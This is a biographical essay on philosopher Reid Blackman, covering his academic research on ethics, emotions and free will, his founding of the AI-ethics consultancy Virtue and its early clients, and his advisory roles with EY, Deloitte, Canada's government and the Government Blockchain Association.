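# Reid Blackman: from philosophy professor to founder of Virtue

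## Philosophical training, teaching and research, to 2018

Reid Blackman is an American philosopher who taught at Colgate University in Hamilton, New York. In 2018 Blackman founded Virtue, a consultancy that advises companies on the ethical risks of artificial intelligence. Until then Blackman was an academic whose research was in the more abstract areas of moral philosophy.

AI ethics is the study of what can go morally wrong or right when people build and use AI systems, and the practical work of preventing the wrongs. For example, a bank might use software to decide who gets a loan, trained on the past decisions of loan officers who turned down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The software may well keep turning them down. The bank then wrongs those applicants, even if nobody there intended it, and it may also be breaking the law and could lose customers once the story gets out.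 Ethical risk is the chance that a company's product or conduct wrongs people, with the reputational, legal and financial damage that may follow. Such damage doesn't always follow a wrong, and a company can also go through a scandal over something that wronged nobody.

### Degrees and posts

Blackman has a BA from Cornell, an MA from Northwestern and a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin. He lists all three degrees in *reid blackman*, his undated profile on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, and the University of Memphis' *Reid Blackman, Ph.D*, a short biography from after the founding of Virtue, gives the same list. The University of Texas library record for his dissertation, *Cultural kindism*, is dated December 2008 and lists Jonathan Dancy and John Deigh as advisors. Blackman was still citing both Dancy, who is known for arguing that moral thought does not need general principles,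 and Deigh, who is known for work on the emotions, ten years later.

Sources differ on Blackman's academic posts. The PhilPeople profile lists him as an assistant professor at Colgate, the entry rank for American professors, and before that as a Fellow at the Parr Center for Ethics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The University of Memphis biography calls him a former "professor of philosophy" at both universities. The profile is the better guide for Chapel Hill, since Blackman wrote it himself and a fellowship is not a professorship, even if fellows often teach. For Colgate, the two agree if "professor" is meant loosely, but the profile is undated and doesn't show whether he was later promoted.

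The dates for Blackman's time at Colgate, 2009 to 2018, come from a question an interviewer asked Blackman. They fit the other evidence well enough. A doctorate at the end of 2008 leaves room for a short fellowship before Colgate, and a journal article with a 2018 copyright still places Blackman in Colgate's philosophy department. Blackman also taught at Northwestern and Texas, though neither the profile nor the Memphis biography mentions it.

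### Good parents and defective wolves

The dissertation begins by criticising twentieth-century ethics. As Blackman describes it, the dominant approach took some things, such as pleasure or knowledge, to be good "full stop", rather than good for somebody or good as a specimen of something. Anyone who holds this must explain what such goodness is, and the explanations conflict. Realists think there are facts about it and antirealists think there aren't. Cognitivists think "pleasure is good" states a belief, which can be true or false, while noncognitivists think it expresses something more like approval. Naturalists think goodness is part of the world that the sciences study, and nonnaturalists think it is something further. Blackman regards these disputes as seemingly irresolvable, and counts it strongly in a theory's favour if the theory avoids them.

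Aristotelians can evaluate a living thing without any view about goodness full stop, because they judge it as a member of its kind. On this view, a wolf that eats with the pack but won't hunt with it is a defective wolf. Traditional Aristotelians judge people in the same way, so they consider a cruel person a defective human being in roughly the sense that the wolf is a defective wolf.

Blackman keeps the form of the Aristotelian account but drops its biology. He argues that nobody has given a foundation for moral judgements that rest on membership in the species, and that trying to supply one may push the Aristotelian back to the approach she wanted to avoid. For example, human beings are by nature cooperative, but they are also by nature fairly good at deceit, so someone who counts only cooperation towards being a good human seems to need some prior idea of what is good.

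Blackman's own theory relies on membership in *cultural* kinds, such as parent, spouse, friend, philosopher and citizen. A set of ends defines each kind. A parent has the welfare of her children as an end, and a philosopher has wisdom. A parent who is indifferent to her children's welfare is therefore defective as a parent. People become open to this sort of evaluation by taking on such roles, not by being born human.

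The theory gives clear verdicts when a role is clear and benign. Its verdict is less obvious for a loyal member of a criminal gang, who may serve the ends of that role perfectly well, or for someone who is vicious to a stranger, since "stranger" doesn't seem to be a role with an end of its own. A man who agrees that he is a bad father may also ask why he should mind, and showing that he is defective as a father doesn't yet give him a reason to change.

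Roles remained Blackman's main subject. In the profile, Blackman describes a project that began with the connection between roles and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It then widened to institutions such as marriage, the healthcare system and government, and to related questions in political philosophy and in social ontology, which asks what sort of thing a marriage or a government is. The Memphis biography's mention of the *European Journal of Philosophy* refers to "Meta-Ethical Realism with Good of a Kind", whose title keeps the dissertation's notion of being good as a member of a kind.

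### What an emotion is about

Blackman also worked on the emotions. Fear is usually fear *of* something, which philosophers call its intentionality. In *Intentionality and Compound Accounts of the Emotions*, Blackman (2013) asked where this intentionality comes from. Most philosophers of emotion hold a compound account, on which an emotion is a whole with parts. Someone's fear of a dog, for example, might include seeing the dog, taking it to be dangerous, feeling her chest tighten, and wanting to back away. Blackman prefers to say that the fear *supervenes* on mental states like these, meaning that the fear cannot differ unless they differ in some way.

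Blackman argues that an emotion's aboutness depends on just one of its underlying states, the evaluative representation. In the example, the fear is a fear of the dog because she takes the dog to be dangerous. Peter Goldie had held that the feeling also contributes, which Blackman denies. Blackman also rejects an account by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, arguing that it misunderstands propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or hoping that something is the case. The states that make up an emotion needn't involve concepts, which presumably means that toddlers and dogs can feel fear too.

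### A reason to feel guilty

Five years later, Blackman used emotions in an argument about morality. In *Reasons for emotion and moral motivation*, published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* (online in 2018, in print in 2019), Blackman (2018) addresses the old question of whether a person who cares nothing for morality has any reason to care.

The paper concerns *normative* reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing or feeling something, as opposed to whatever actually moves a person. Internalism is the view that a person's normative reasons depend on what she wants and cares about, or perhaps would come to want if she thought things through. Externalism is the view that at least some reasons hold for a person whatever her motives. The philosopher Bernard Williams, the most influential internalist, imagined a man who treats his wife badly and, when told that he has a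 reason to be nicer to her, sincerely replies that he doesn't care. Williams thought that one can call this man cruel or selfish, but that it is a mistake to insist he has a reason to change if nothing in his existing motives would lead him to.

Blackman comes at such people through what they have reason to feel. The argument runs like this:

1. There are reasons for emotion. A person can have a reason to feel grateful or afraid, much as she can have a reason to take an umbrella.
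2. Emotions represent their objects in a normative light, and they also motivate. Someone who feels guilty sees what she did as wrong and feels some pull towards making amends.
3. Whether a person has a reason for an emotion depends partly on whether the emotion represents its object accurately.
4. Reasons for emotion do not depend on the person's prior motives. (This is externalism about reasons for emotion.)
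5. So anyone who has wronged a friend has a reason to feel guilt, and that includes someone who couldn't care less about the friend.
6. Since guilt involves being moved to make amends, that person has a reason to be so moved.

Nothing here turns on the details of the friendship, and the conclusion is quite general: all rational agents have reasons to be morally motivated.

The word "partly" in step 3 matters because Blackman's argument requires only that accuracy supply some reason, not a decisive one. A joke at a funeral may be funny, so that amusement is accurate, and there may still be excellent reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson, whom Blackman also cites here, emphasized this difference between an emotion that fits its object and one that it would be good to have, and Blackman's argument can allow for it.

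The argument depends mostly on step 4, for which the paper gives no positive argument. Blackman instead argues that the alternative, internalism about reasons for emotion, is implausible. If two people have betrayed the same friend in the same way, and only one of them cares about the friend, guilt would be equally accurate in both. Yet the internalist seems forced to say that only the one who cares has a reason to feel guilty, at least if the other has no further motive that would lead her to feel it. Reasons for belief don't depend on a person's motives in this way. A driver who has seen the gap where a bridge stood has a reason to believe the bridge is down, even if she would much rather it were still standing.

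An internalist might answer that emotions are too unlike beliefs for the comparison to help. Emotions motivate, which is the claim in step 2, and if reasons for action depend on prior motives because actions need motives, perhaps reasons for emotion do too. It is less clear whether this can be made into a proper argument. Blackman challenges the internalist either to justify internalism about reasons for emotion in a way nobody has yet articulated or to give up on reasons for emotion altogether.

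One could deny that there are reasons for emotions, as Barry Maguire does in "There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes", which Blackman cites. Maguire argues that reasons have weights, add up and compete, and that the facts that make an emotion fitting are not reasons because they don't work that way. If he is right, step 1 is false and the argument fails. But then one can no longer tell the person who betrayed her friend that she has a reason to feel guilty, only that guilt would be fitting.

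A different objection draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between justifying and requiring reasons. A justifying reason makes it rationally permissible to do something that would otherwise be foolish. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to do something, unless another consideration outweighs it. The fact that a stranger is drowning may justify a dangerous swim, but it does not make staying on the beach irrational. If the accuracy of guilt only justifies guilt, then someone who wronged her friend makes no rational mistake by feeling no guilt or by not being moved to make amends.

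This weakens the conclusion more than it refutes it. The paper's claim is that everyone *has* reasons to be morally motivated, and a reason that merely justifies is still a reason that doesn't depend on prior motives. But philosophers who want to show that morality has authority over everyone have usually wanted to show more than that people may feel guilty. For them, the argument also needs the claim that at least some reasons for guilt require people to feel it.

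Another gap lies between being moved and acting. Step 6 establishes a reason to be *moved* to make amends. Williams's husband could accept that and still deny that he has a reason to *make* them. Closing the gap would require a principle connecting reasons to have a motive with reasons to act on it. Such a principle sounds plausible, but it is an extra premise.

### Doing otherwise

The *Erkenntnis* paper that the Memphis biography alludes to is "Why Compatibilists Need Alternative Possibilities". Compatibilists hold that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some compatibilists accept that determinism would leave nobody able to do otherwise and base responsibility on something else, but Blackman argues that this concedes too much.

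Suppose that determinism is true and rules out doing otherwise. Then a man who breaks a promise could not have kept it. If "ought" implies "can", as most philosophers accept, it isn't the case that he ought to have kept it. The same reasoning applies to everyone who ever failed to do anything, so people never fail to do what they ought to have done. Similar reasoning about reasons implies that nobody ever has a reason to do anything except what they actually do. Both results are false. Blackman concludes that compatibilists should reject the principle that produced them and defend a sense in which people can do otherwise even in a deterministic world.

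One critic has objected that the argument doesn't distinguish carefully enough between stronger and weaker senses of "can". The promise-breaker has the memory and the means to keep promises, so he can keep them in the weaker sense, but perhaps not in the stronger sense, which holds fixed the exact state of the world beforehand. If "ought" implies only the weaker "can", and determinism rules out only the stronger one, the false results don't follow and the concession is harmless.

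### Marx and the robots

None of these papers is about technology, but Blackman discussed technology and labour in the classroom when teaching Karl Marx. As early as 2002, six years before his doctorate, he talked with students about robots.

Marx's writing offers plenty of material for such a discussion. In *Capital*, Marx asks why machines that could shorten the working day so often lengthened it, and answers that factory owners buy machines to make more profit from each worker rather than to give workers more free time. Machines also put people out of work, and the unemployed then hold down the wages of those who still have jobs. Robots that could do nearly everything would take this displacement to its extreme. By Marx's reasoning, whether they brought most people leisure or destitution would depend on who owned them.

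## The founding of Virtue and its first clients

Blackman left Colgate in 2018 to found Virtue. He has given several accounts of why, the fullest in *Changemakers*, an interview about two years later with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. He said he saw problems he could solve. Customers were publicly turning on companies under slogans like #DeleteFacebook, #DeleteUber and #BoycottStarbucks. The companies' reputations were at stake, and they didn't know how to think about ethics or put it into practice. Engineers were also warning about the ethical implications of AI. Blackman expected both the backlash and the problems engineers warned about to cost businesses money, and decided there was a market for ethics consulting.

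Blackman also had reasons to leave academia. He loved philosophy but disliked writing for its journals, which by his estimate accept 5 to 10% of submissions. He said he spent about a tenth of his time getting a paper's core idea right and the rest defending it against anonymous reviewers. He wanted to be in New York City, which is far from Colgate.

The story Blackman told Unite.AI, a news site about AI, starts earlier. As a graduate student he started a wholesale fireworks company, and at Colgate he mentored students in Thought Into Action, the university's program for student entrepreneurs. In this version he had to wait for companies to want ethical advice, which they began to do with Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. An author biography of Blackman also lists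 the fireworks company, along with a job as a flying trapeze instructor.

In both accounts, public scandal created the demand, and they partly refer to the same events. #DeleteFacebook spread in March 2018 because of Cambridge Analytica, and #BoycottStarbucks a month later, after police arrested two Black men who were waiting in a Philadelphia Starbucks. The All Tech Is Human interview adds the engineers' warnings, which help explain why a moral philosopher turned to AI, and his reasons for wanting to leave. The Unite.AI interview adds his business experience, which helps explain why he started a company rather than looking for a job at one.

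*Ethics Consulting in Industry*, a chapter Blackman wrote with the philosopher Michael Brent, gives a third account that fits less well with the other two. It states that Blackman never believed he would do anything other than teach, research and publish in philosophy. This is a little surprising, since he had already founded one company and was waiting for the market for another, but the accounts could describe different periods of his life. The chapter also gives a longer list of scandals. It states that Enron, Tyco and WorldCom should have convinced businesses that they needed ethics consultants, but that it took Volkswagen, Cambridge Analytica and Boeing, among others, to do so. Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes happened in October 2018 and March 2019, so they can't have had much to do with the founding of Virtue, though they may well have helped it find clients.

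Blackman was at least right that there was a market. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), critics of how technology companies were approaching ethics, described it in *Owning Ethics* as "arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle".

### A coffee company

One of Virtue's earliest clients was a startup of 17 people, 3 of them women. Blackman told All Tech Is Human that the company's culture was highly competitive and "bro-y", that there had been sexually explicit comments, and that the chief executive feared a lawsuit. The chief executive also expected the company to grow very fast, which made the problem more urgent because habits are harder to change in a larger company.

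Blackman didn't name the startup, but he mentioned that the *Wall Street Journal* had profiled the work. The Takeout's *Wisdom From A Philosopher*, a sarcastic summary of the *Journal*'s article, identifies the company as Kitu Life, which makes a bottled coffee called Super Coffee. Three brothers named DeCicco, all former college athletes, founded it. They tended to hire people they already knew, and the office jokes included antisemitic ones. The Takeout names Jordan DeCicco as chief executive and says he had studied under Blackman at Colgate. It seems to have mixed up the brothers, because in a Brandeis University podcast Jim DeCicco appears as chief executive and talks about majoring in philosophy at Colgate.

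DeCicco wanted to stop the bad behaviour without the bureaucracy he associated with human resources consultants, so he hired Blackman, his old professor, at $500 to $600 an hour. Blackman looked at a photo of the team on LinkedIn, saw mostly white men, and told the company it was risking disaster. He then wrote a two-page ethics statement that included specific actions, such as advertising jobs where people other than white men would see them. He also recommended buying coffee beans from suppliers that treated their workers better, but Kitu rejected that advice, saying it lacked the resources.

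By the time of the *Journal*'s article, Kitu had 66 employees, including 22 women and 11 members of minorities, though some people may be in both groups. Women's share of the staff had risen from about 18% to 33%. It's hard to know how much of this was Blackman's doing. Kitu had nearly quadrupled in size, so it would soon have run out of former teammates to hire and would probably have become more mixed anyway. The numbers also don't show whether the comments and jokes in the original complaint stopped. Blackman said that "we" were very happy with the results, and that he and the company had turned its values into processes and practices, but he gave no measure of behaviour.

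The client, Super Coffee, has confirmed the engagement and apparently thought well enough of it to discuss it more than once. In strategy+business' *Super Coffee's high-energy disruption* (2021), Jim DeCicco recalled hiring an ethicist, his former philosophy professor, in 2018, when the company had about 20 employees. The ethicist helped the company define its values, and they agreed that it needed a diverse staff to get diverse ideas. In *How the Brothers Behind Super Coffee Put Its Bro Culture on Ice*, an episode of the podcast FOMO Sapiens, DeCicco also discussed the ethics statement and the effect of hiring an ethicist.

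But DeCicco also told strategy+business that he hired a diversity and inclusion coach in the summer of 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Until then, he said, he hadn't realised how some of his words and actions affected other people at the company, so the ethics statement hadn't taught him this.

### Microchips in the hand

Biohax is a Swedish company that implants microchips in people's hands. The chip is about the size of a grain of rice, sits between the thumb and index finger, and works like a swipe card. It can open doors, pay for the metro, and store medical information for a hospital to read in an emergency. Chips of this kind have no battery. CSIS's *Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt about Human Microchips* explains that they draw power from the magnetic field of a reader, which has to be within a few inches of the hand, so they cannot broadcast the wearer's location across a city,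 as some people fear.

Many of Biohax's potential customers were employers, so an employee might agree to an implant because she was afraid of annoying her boss rather than because she wanted one. Blackman told All Tech Is Human that he worked with Biohax on a program for deploying the chips, and he gave three of its rules.

Under one of these rules, Biohax will not work with an employer that requires or pressures its employees to have the implant. The rule works well when an employer makes the chip a condition of the job, but subtler pressure is harder for Biohax to detect. For example, an employee who still carries a card may feel that she is being difficult if everyone else on her team opens the door with a wave of the hand.

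The chip also belongs to the employee, even if the employer paid for it. An employee who leaves for another job can hand back a swipe card, but she would need a minor procedure to hand back an implant, and an employer that owned the implant might claim a say in whether she had it removed. Ownership also lets her keep using the chip for other things. It doesn't settle who controls the record of which doors she opened and when, and Blackman mentioned no rule about that. The employer's readers collect that record just as they would with a card.

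Finally, potential users go through what Biohax calls "inboarding", to make their consent as informed as possible. For five days they wear the chip under a sticker on the hand, which simulates having the implant. They can find out whether the chip is useful or a nuisance, and can change their minds by peeling it off. They cannot learn from the trial what the insertion is like, or how they will feel in five years about having a chip under their skin.

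These rules are sensible and protect people who weren't Virtue's clients, but Blackman's interview is the only known account of them. CSIS describes Biohax as Sweden's top provider of chip implants, which confirms only that the company existed and mattered in its field. Nobody else has reported that Biohax adopted the rules, turned away an employer because of them, or found that anyone declined the implant after five days with a sticker.

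### Selling ethics as risk

Both jobs began with business concerns. Kitu's chief executive feared a lawsuit, and Biohax wanted clients and regulators to trust it. Blackman regards this as normal. When All Tech Is Human asked whether ethical risk was the best way for technology companies to look at ethics, he said it was best in the sense of "the one most likely to lead to a sale and thus impact". Corporations have tended to regard ethics as fluffy or naive, and a consultant can't reliably win their business by promising a clear conscience. But they already spend money on protecting their brands, so they will listen to someone who presents ethics as part of that.

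A consultant has to motivate people, and people can have a moral reason to act without being motivated by it. Blackman can therefore appeal to what companies already want and still hold the view in his 2018 paper that moral reasons don't depend on what anyone wants.

The more serious worry is about wrongs that don't hurt the company. A lender's software might reject good applicants who never learn why, and so never sue or complain to a newspaper. If the lender cares about ethics only as a business risk, and correctly judges that nobody will notice, it has no reason to fix the software. It might even conclude that the easiest way to reduce its ethical risk is to be more secretive.

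Moss and Metcalf (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies*, raised a related concern about "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. Outside critics push them to challenge the company's core business, while the company wants predictable processes that serve the bottom line. Moss and Metcalf wrote that the pressure to fit in "ratchets down the capacity to object to ethically questionable products". They were not writing about Blackman. An outside consultant can speak more freely than an employee who hopes for promotion, but one who wants to be hired again still has to be acceptable to the client.

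Blackman's answer is in the words "and thus impact". If companies won't buy ethical advice presented as ethics, a consultant who refuses to sell it as risk will end up giving them no advice, and the people whom the product wrongs will be no better off. This is a good defence of the pitch. A consultant can get hired by talking about lawsuits and then look for every kind of wrong, whether or not it would cost the company money.

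Blackman seems to want to do that. In the same interview he complained that people approach technology ethics like a game of whack-a-mole, going after algorithmic bias and then unexplainable outputs as each becomes a current issue. He wants a systematic search instead. A company that thinks only about bias, and not about justice more generally, may fail to notice that its product will worsen existing inequalities of wealth. A systematic search would find this problem, but it may never cost the company money, so the business case wouldn't give the company much reason to act.

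The coffee beans are a small example of this. Blackman raised the treatment of workers at Kitu's suppliers, so thinking in terms of risk didn't stop him from noticing it. Kitu followed the advice about hiring, where it feared a lawsuit, but not the advice about beans, which would have meant paying more to help people who were in no position to sue. The company may have been unable to afford it, but I think even someone who isn't cynical about business could expect the same pattern elsewhere.

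### Who should do the analysis

Blackman also argues that companies need trained ethicists, by which he means people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, if not a doctorate. He agrees that engineers can follow guidelines on, for example, where to get data, which data they may combine, and how to think about algorithmic bias and unintended consequences. But he told All Tech Is Human that there will always be grey areas, and that ethicists can help a company work through them to a responsible conclusion. He compared them to the bioethicists who work in medicine.

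Others want engineers and designers to do the ethical analysis themselves. Built In Austin's *A Day in the Life of a Tech Ethicist* (2020) describes a method that Will Griffin developed at the AI company Hypergiant over about four months, starting with a survey of work at Stanford and Harvard. Griffin wanted everyone involved in making a product to ask three questions based on Immanuel Kant's ethics: whether the company developed this use of the technology with a positive intent, what the world would look like if every company in every industry used technology in this way, and whether the technology benefits people or only uses them as a means to an end. Susan Liautaud, who advises organisations on ethics, goes further. In Stanford HAI's *Susan Liautaud*, she calls for people to "democratize ethics".

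Griffin's three questions work quite well on the Biohax case. An engineer who imagines every employer offering implants will soon see that refusing one could become difficult, a subtle pressure that a rule about individual employers may not address. The question about using people as a means leads to the issue of consent. The three questions are less likely to lead anyone to ask who owns the chip when an employee resigns, though an employment lawyer might have raised that before a philosopher did.

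The Kitu case doesn't help Blackman much here either. The Takeout joked that nobody needs a philosopher, at those rates, to see that a photo of white men contains mostly white men. DeCicco may have needed to hear it from someone he respected, but that shows the value of a former teacher rather than of a doctorate in philosophy.

Better evidence for Blackman's view would be a case where the facts are clear but people still don't know what to do. Suppose a bank wants its loan software to treat two groups fairly. The software could approve the same share of each group, or it could approve everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above the same line. If the groups differ in income and savings, it usually can't do both. An engineer can calculate the effects of each policy, but not which one is fairer. A philosopher will have spent years on questions like this and can at least explain the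 idea of fairness behind each policy and what follows from it, although philosophers disagree about the answers too.

This makes it plausible that training in ethics helps, but less plausible that only a philosophy degree provides that training. The comparison with medicine supports this, since hospital ethics advisers come from medicine, nursing, law and theology as well as philosophy. Blackman also has an obvious interest in the answer, because he is a trained ethicist whom companies can hire.

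His division of labour also has a practical difficulty. Engineers have to recognise a grey area before they can pass it to an ethicist, and recognising one already requires some ethical analysis. So even a company with several philosophers on call needs engineers who can do some of this work. Perhaps companies should ask how much expert help a given product needs. In The Daily Cardinal's *What about ethics* (2023), Blackman said that the need for ethicists grows with the threat to "a minimally decent life". On that view, a hospital's algorithm for deciding who gets follow-up care needs an ethicist far more than an app that recommends restaurants.

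### From company culture to AI programs

A coffee company's jokes and a chip that opens doors have little to do with AI, and the University of Memphis biography, from Virtue's early years, describes an ethics consultancy that works on both company culture and emerging technology. Virtue later narrowed its focus, and a profile of Blackman for Metaverse Safety Week calls it an AI ethical risk consultancy that designs Responsible AI programs and provides training.

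Virtue starts with training, so that the people who will build, buy and oversee AI systems know what the ethical risks are. The client then needs an AI ethics statement, which is more useful if it commits the client to specific actions. A bank, for example, could commit to comparing how its loan software treats different groups before using it, and to giving rejected applicants a reason they can understand. Saying only that the bank values fairness would rule out almost nothing. At Kitu, Blackman had also tried to define the company's values as concretely as possible.

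The next step is to assess the gaps between what the statement promises and what the company does. The bank may have nobody assigned to run the comparison, or it may have bought the software from a supplier that won't explain its outputs. The statement has to come first because it is the standard for the assessment.

The client can then set up the lasting parts of an AI ethical risk program. Ethical risk due diligence examines a product's features and how people might use it, including in ways its designers didn't intend. It ends in recommendations to change the product or restrict its use. The Biohax rules were an early example of such restrictions. A committee considers the hard cases, so it is the natural place for Blackman's trained ethicists. Monitoring continues after launch because software that treats applicants fairly one year may not do so the next.

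The clients have become much larger. Brent and Blackman say they range from startups to Fortune 500 companies, and the Metaverse Safety Week profile names Amazon, Etsy, Kraft Heinz, Merck, US Bank and Nationwide. Stern Strategy Group, an agency that represents Blackman, adds the mining company Anglo American and the accounting and consulting firms EY and Deloitte on its page *Find A Speaker or Advisor*. A recent profile of Blackman on the management site People Managing People also lists Amazon, Merck and US Bank. It describes his work as advising organisations on the ethical, legal and reputational risks of AI, so the pitch has changed little since 2018.

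These client lists all come from profiles that promote Blackman as a speaker, author or adviser. That isn't a reason to doubt that the companies paid him, since false claims about clients this large would be easy to expose. But the lists don't show whether a company built a program with Virtue or bought an afternoon of training, and they don't give results. The public record has more detail about Blackman's work for a coffee startup with 17 employees than about his work for Amazon.

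## Advisory posts with firms, public bodies and associations

Blackman has also held advisory posts with two of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, a government and two associations. Ernst & Young (now EY) and the Government Blockchain Association each announced his appointment. The only evidence for the other three posts is Blackman's own biography, which exists in many versions, presumably because he or his agents send it to conferences, publishers and podcasts.

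The versions help to date the posts, since a post that moves from the present tense to the past has probably ended in the meantime. AIhub's *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2022) carries a version from 3 August 2022. His agency, Stern Strategy Group, last edited one profile on 12 August 2022 and a newer one in April 2025. The version from Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, dates from about 2023, when he was on its award shortlist. *Reid Blackman, PhD*, a speaker page from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), was online in spring 2026. The other versions are undated, and their place in the table is inferred from their content.

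| Biography | Date | EY | Deloitte | Canada | Government Blockchain Association | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Memphis | after September 2019 | current | – | – | – | current |
| Blackman, Portobello Bookshop | after March 2020 | past | – | – | current | current |
| Blackman, AbeBooks | before August 2022 | past | current | – | current | – |
| AIhub | August 2022 | past | past | – | current | – |
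| Stern Strategy Group | August 2022 | past | past | – | current | – |
| Thinkers50 | about 2023 | past | past | current | current | – |
| Stern Strategy Group | April 2025 | past | past | current | current | – |
| NACD | online in spring 2026 | past | past | past | past | – |
| Blackman, Metaverse Safety Week | undated | past | past | past | – | – |
| Blackman, People Managing People | undated | – | – | past | – | – |

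A dash in the table may mean that a post had ended, that it hadn't started, or that someone left it out to shorten the biography. Copied biographies can also be wrong. Thinking on Paper's *Building Ethical AI*, the web page for a podcast interview, lists the EY, Deloitte and Canadian posts in the present tense. But it also mentions Blackman's own podcast, which began in 2024, more than a year after the Deloitte post ended.

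### Ernst & Young's AI Advisory Board

Blackman's post with EY is the best documented of the five. EY (2019) announced in September of that year that it had set up its first AI Advisory Board. The board was to develop "rigorous approaches" to the ethical challenges of emerging technologies and help carry out strategies for building AI that people can trust. Nigel Duffy, EY's global AI leader, headed it. He and other EY leaders were to meet the board regularly, starting in London the following month.

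Blackman sat on the four-member board with Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at Bristol; Lise Getoor, a professor of computer science at Santa Cruz; and Luciano Floridi, a professor of philosophy and the ethics of information at Oxford. EY called all four "academic professionals", although Blackman had left Colgate the year before and was the only one without a university post. The announcement also described him as a former fellow at Chapel Hill rather than a former professor there, which matches his PhilPeople profile.

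It's fairly easy to see why EY wanted him. Duffy said there was plenty of talk about the dangers of unethical AI and too little about how to turn the concerns into action, which is close to what Blackman was telling Virtue's clients. It's harder to tell whether the board had much effect on EY, because the announcement came out before the first meeting and describes only the board's purpose.

The University of Memphis biography also calls Blackman a "Senior Advisor to Ernst & Young", apparently as a role separate from his seat on the board. The title may refer to consulting work, since his agency lists EY among the companies that have relied on him, or it may be a grander name for the board seat. No later version of the biography repeats it.

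His time on the board was over by August 2022 and probably well before. His biography at the Portobello Bookshop, which seems to be older than the Deloitte post, says he "sat on" the board. The usual wording, "was a founding member", doesn't show whether he had left, because a founding member is still one after leaving. EY later created a different body, a Global AI Advisory Council with advisers from business, government and academia, to act as a sounding board for the firm (EY, 2024). None of Blackman's biographies mentions a place on it.

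### The Deloitte AI Institute

Deloitte, one of EY's main competitors, describes its AI Institute as a way of connecting businesses to the wider world of AI through "perspectives and analysis". The institute is a research and publishing arm of the consulting firm, and its principal publication is a report on how companies are using AI.

Blackman was a senior advisor there. His author biography on AbeBooks describes this post in the present tense and his EY board seat in the past tense, and by 3 August 2022 both were described in the past tense. He therefore seems to have moved from EY to its rival, and to have left the rival before or around the time his first book came out in July 2022. His Metaverse Safety Week biography calls both posts "external", which makes clear that he was never on either firm's staff.

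Blackman's biographies are the only direct evidence for the post, and they don't specify what he advised on, how often, or whether Deloitte paid him. At the end of August 2022 he published an article on explainability with Beena Ammanath, who led the institute. This is some indirect support, because it shows that he worked with the person he would have been advising.

Both firms sell advice about AI, as Virtue does, so in a sense Blackman was advising his competitors. But a consultancy with a handful of people can't do the work of a firm with hundreds of thousands, and the association helps it a good deal when it approaches a bank or a drug company.

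### The Canadian government

The Canadian post is the most impressive on the list, but its nature is the least clear. From about 2023, Blackman's biographies call him an advisor to the Canadian government "on federal AI regulations". They name no law, department or official, and don't say whether he had a contract, sat on a committee, or was one of many people whom officials consulted. Canada has a standing Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Member biographies*, published by the federal innovation department (ISED), lists an executive from the Canadian AI company Cohere among its members. None of Blackman's biographies claims a seat on the council, though one would be worth listing.

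The law is most likely the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). According to the law firm Blakes, the government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed the privacy law for private companies. AIDA would have put obligations on "high-impact" AI systems, which it did not yet define. It would also have created an AI and Data Commissioner to help the minister enforce it, and made it an offence to use or make available an AI system likely to cause serious harm.

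The timing fits, since neither biography from August 2022 mentions Canada, but the one from about 2023, when the bill was before Parliament, does. If this is right, Blackman probably had no part in the original text, which was public before he claimed any role. He could have advised on amendments or on regulations in the narrower Canadian sense, meaning the detailed rules a government makes under an act after it passes. Much was left to decide in such rules because "high-impact" was still undefined.

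"Federal AI regulations" could also mean Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in place since 2019 and applies to federal institutions' own use of automated systems, such as software that helps officials sort benefit applications. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced changes after a third review of the directive, and officials might have wanted outside advice on such occasions. But AIDA remains the better guess, because "federal AI regulations" would be a strange name for a directive to government departments.

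The outcome of Blackman's advice depends on which guess is correct. The directive is still in force, but AIDA never became law. Bill C-27, which contained it, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) dates the act's end to the dissolution of Parliament before that year's election. The two dates are compatible because a new session can revive a bill after prorogation but not after dissolution. The law firm BLG (2026) reports that the national AI strategy of June 2026 does not bring the act back. The government now relies on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights law, and on rules for particular industries.

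AIDA was criticized both while it lasted and afterwards. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, an academic study of the act, objects that the innovation department was trying to both promote and regulate AI, that it consulted the public too little, and that the act left out workers' rights. If the department consulted so little, it would be useful to know who advised it and what they said. McInnes Cooper (2025) argued that AI legislation should cover government as well as business, because a government can do far worse things with AI than a bank or a grocery store can. The firm also thought the act could be challenged as unconstitutional, because Ottawa has no authority over, say, a computer scientist doing basic research at a Canadian university.

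In the Thinking on Paper interview, Blackman said that the function of regulators, "at a minimum", is to protect people from the worst, and that social benefit is fine but comes second to "let's not blow everything up". He would first specify the nightmares, then work out which controls would prevent them. He also praised the European Union's AI Act. A law built around serious harms and high-impact systems suits this outlook quite well. McInnes Cooper's complaint arguably does too, since someone who starts from the worst outcomes has little reason to leave out the police and the army. But Blackman made these remarks on a podcast, and they don't show that he said the same to Canadian officials.

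In April 2025, three months after the bill died, Stern Strategy Group's biography of Blackman still described him, in the present tense, as advising the government. Later versions use "has served", "has also advised" and "advised".

### The Government Blockchain Association

A blockchain is a shared digital record copied across many computers so that no single party can quietly change it. Bitcoin runs on one, and some governments have considered using them for land registries and medical records. The Government Blockchain Association is not part of any government, despite its name. The Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Blockchain Assurance and Standardization* describes it as a non-profit with members in hundreds of government offices. The association hosts that coalition, which develops standards for checking that blockchain systems are reliable.

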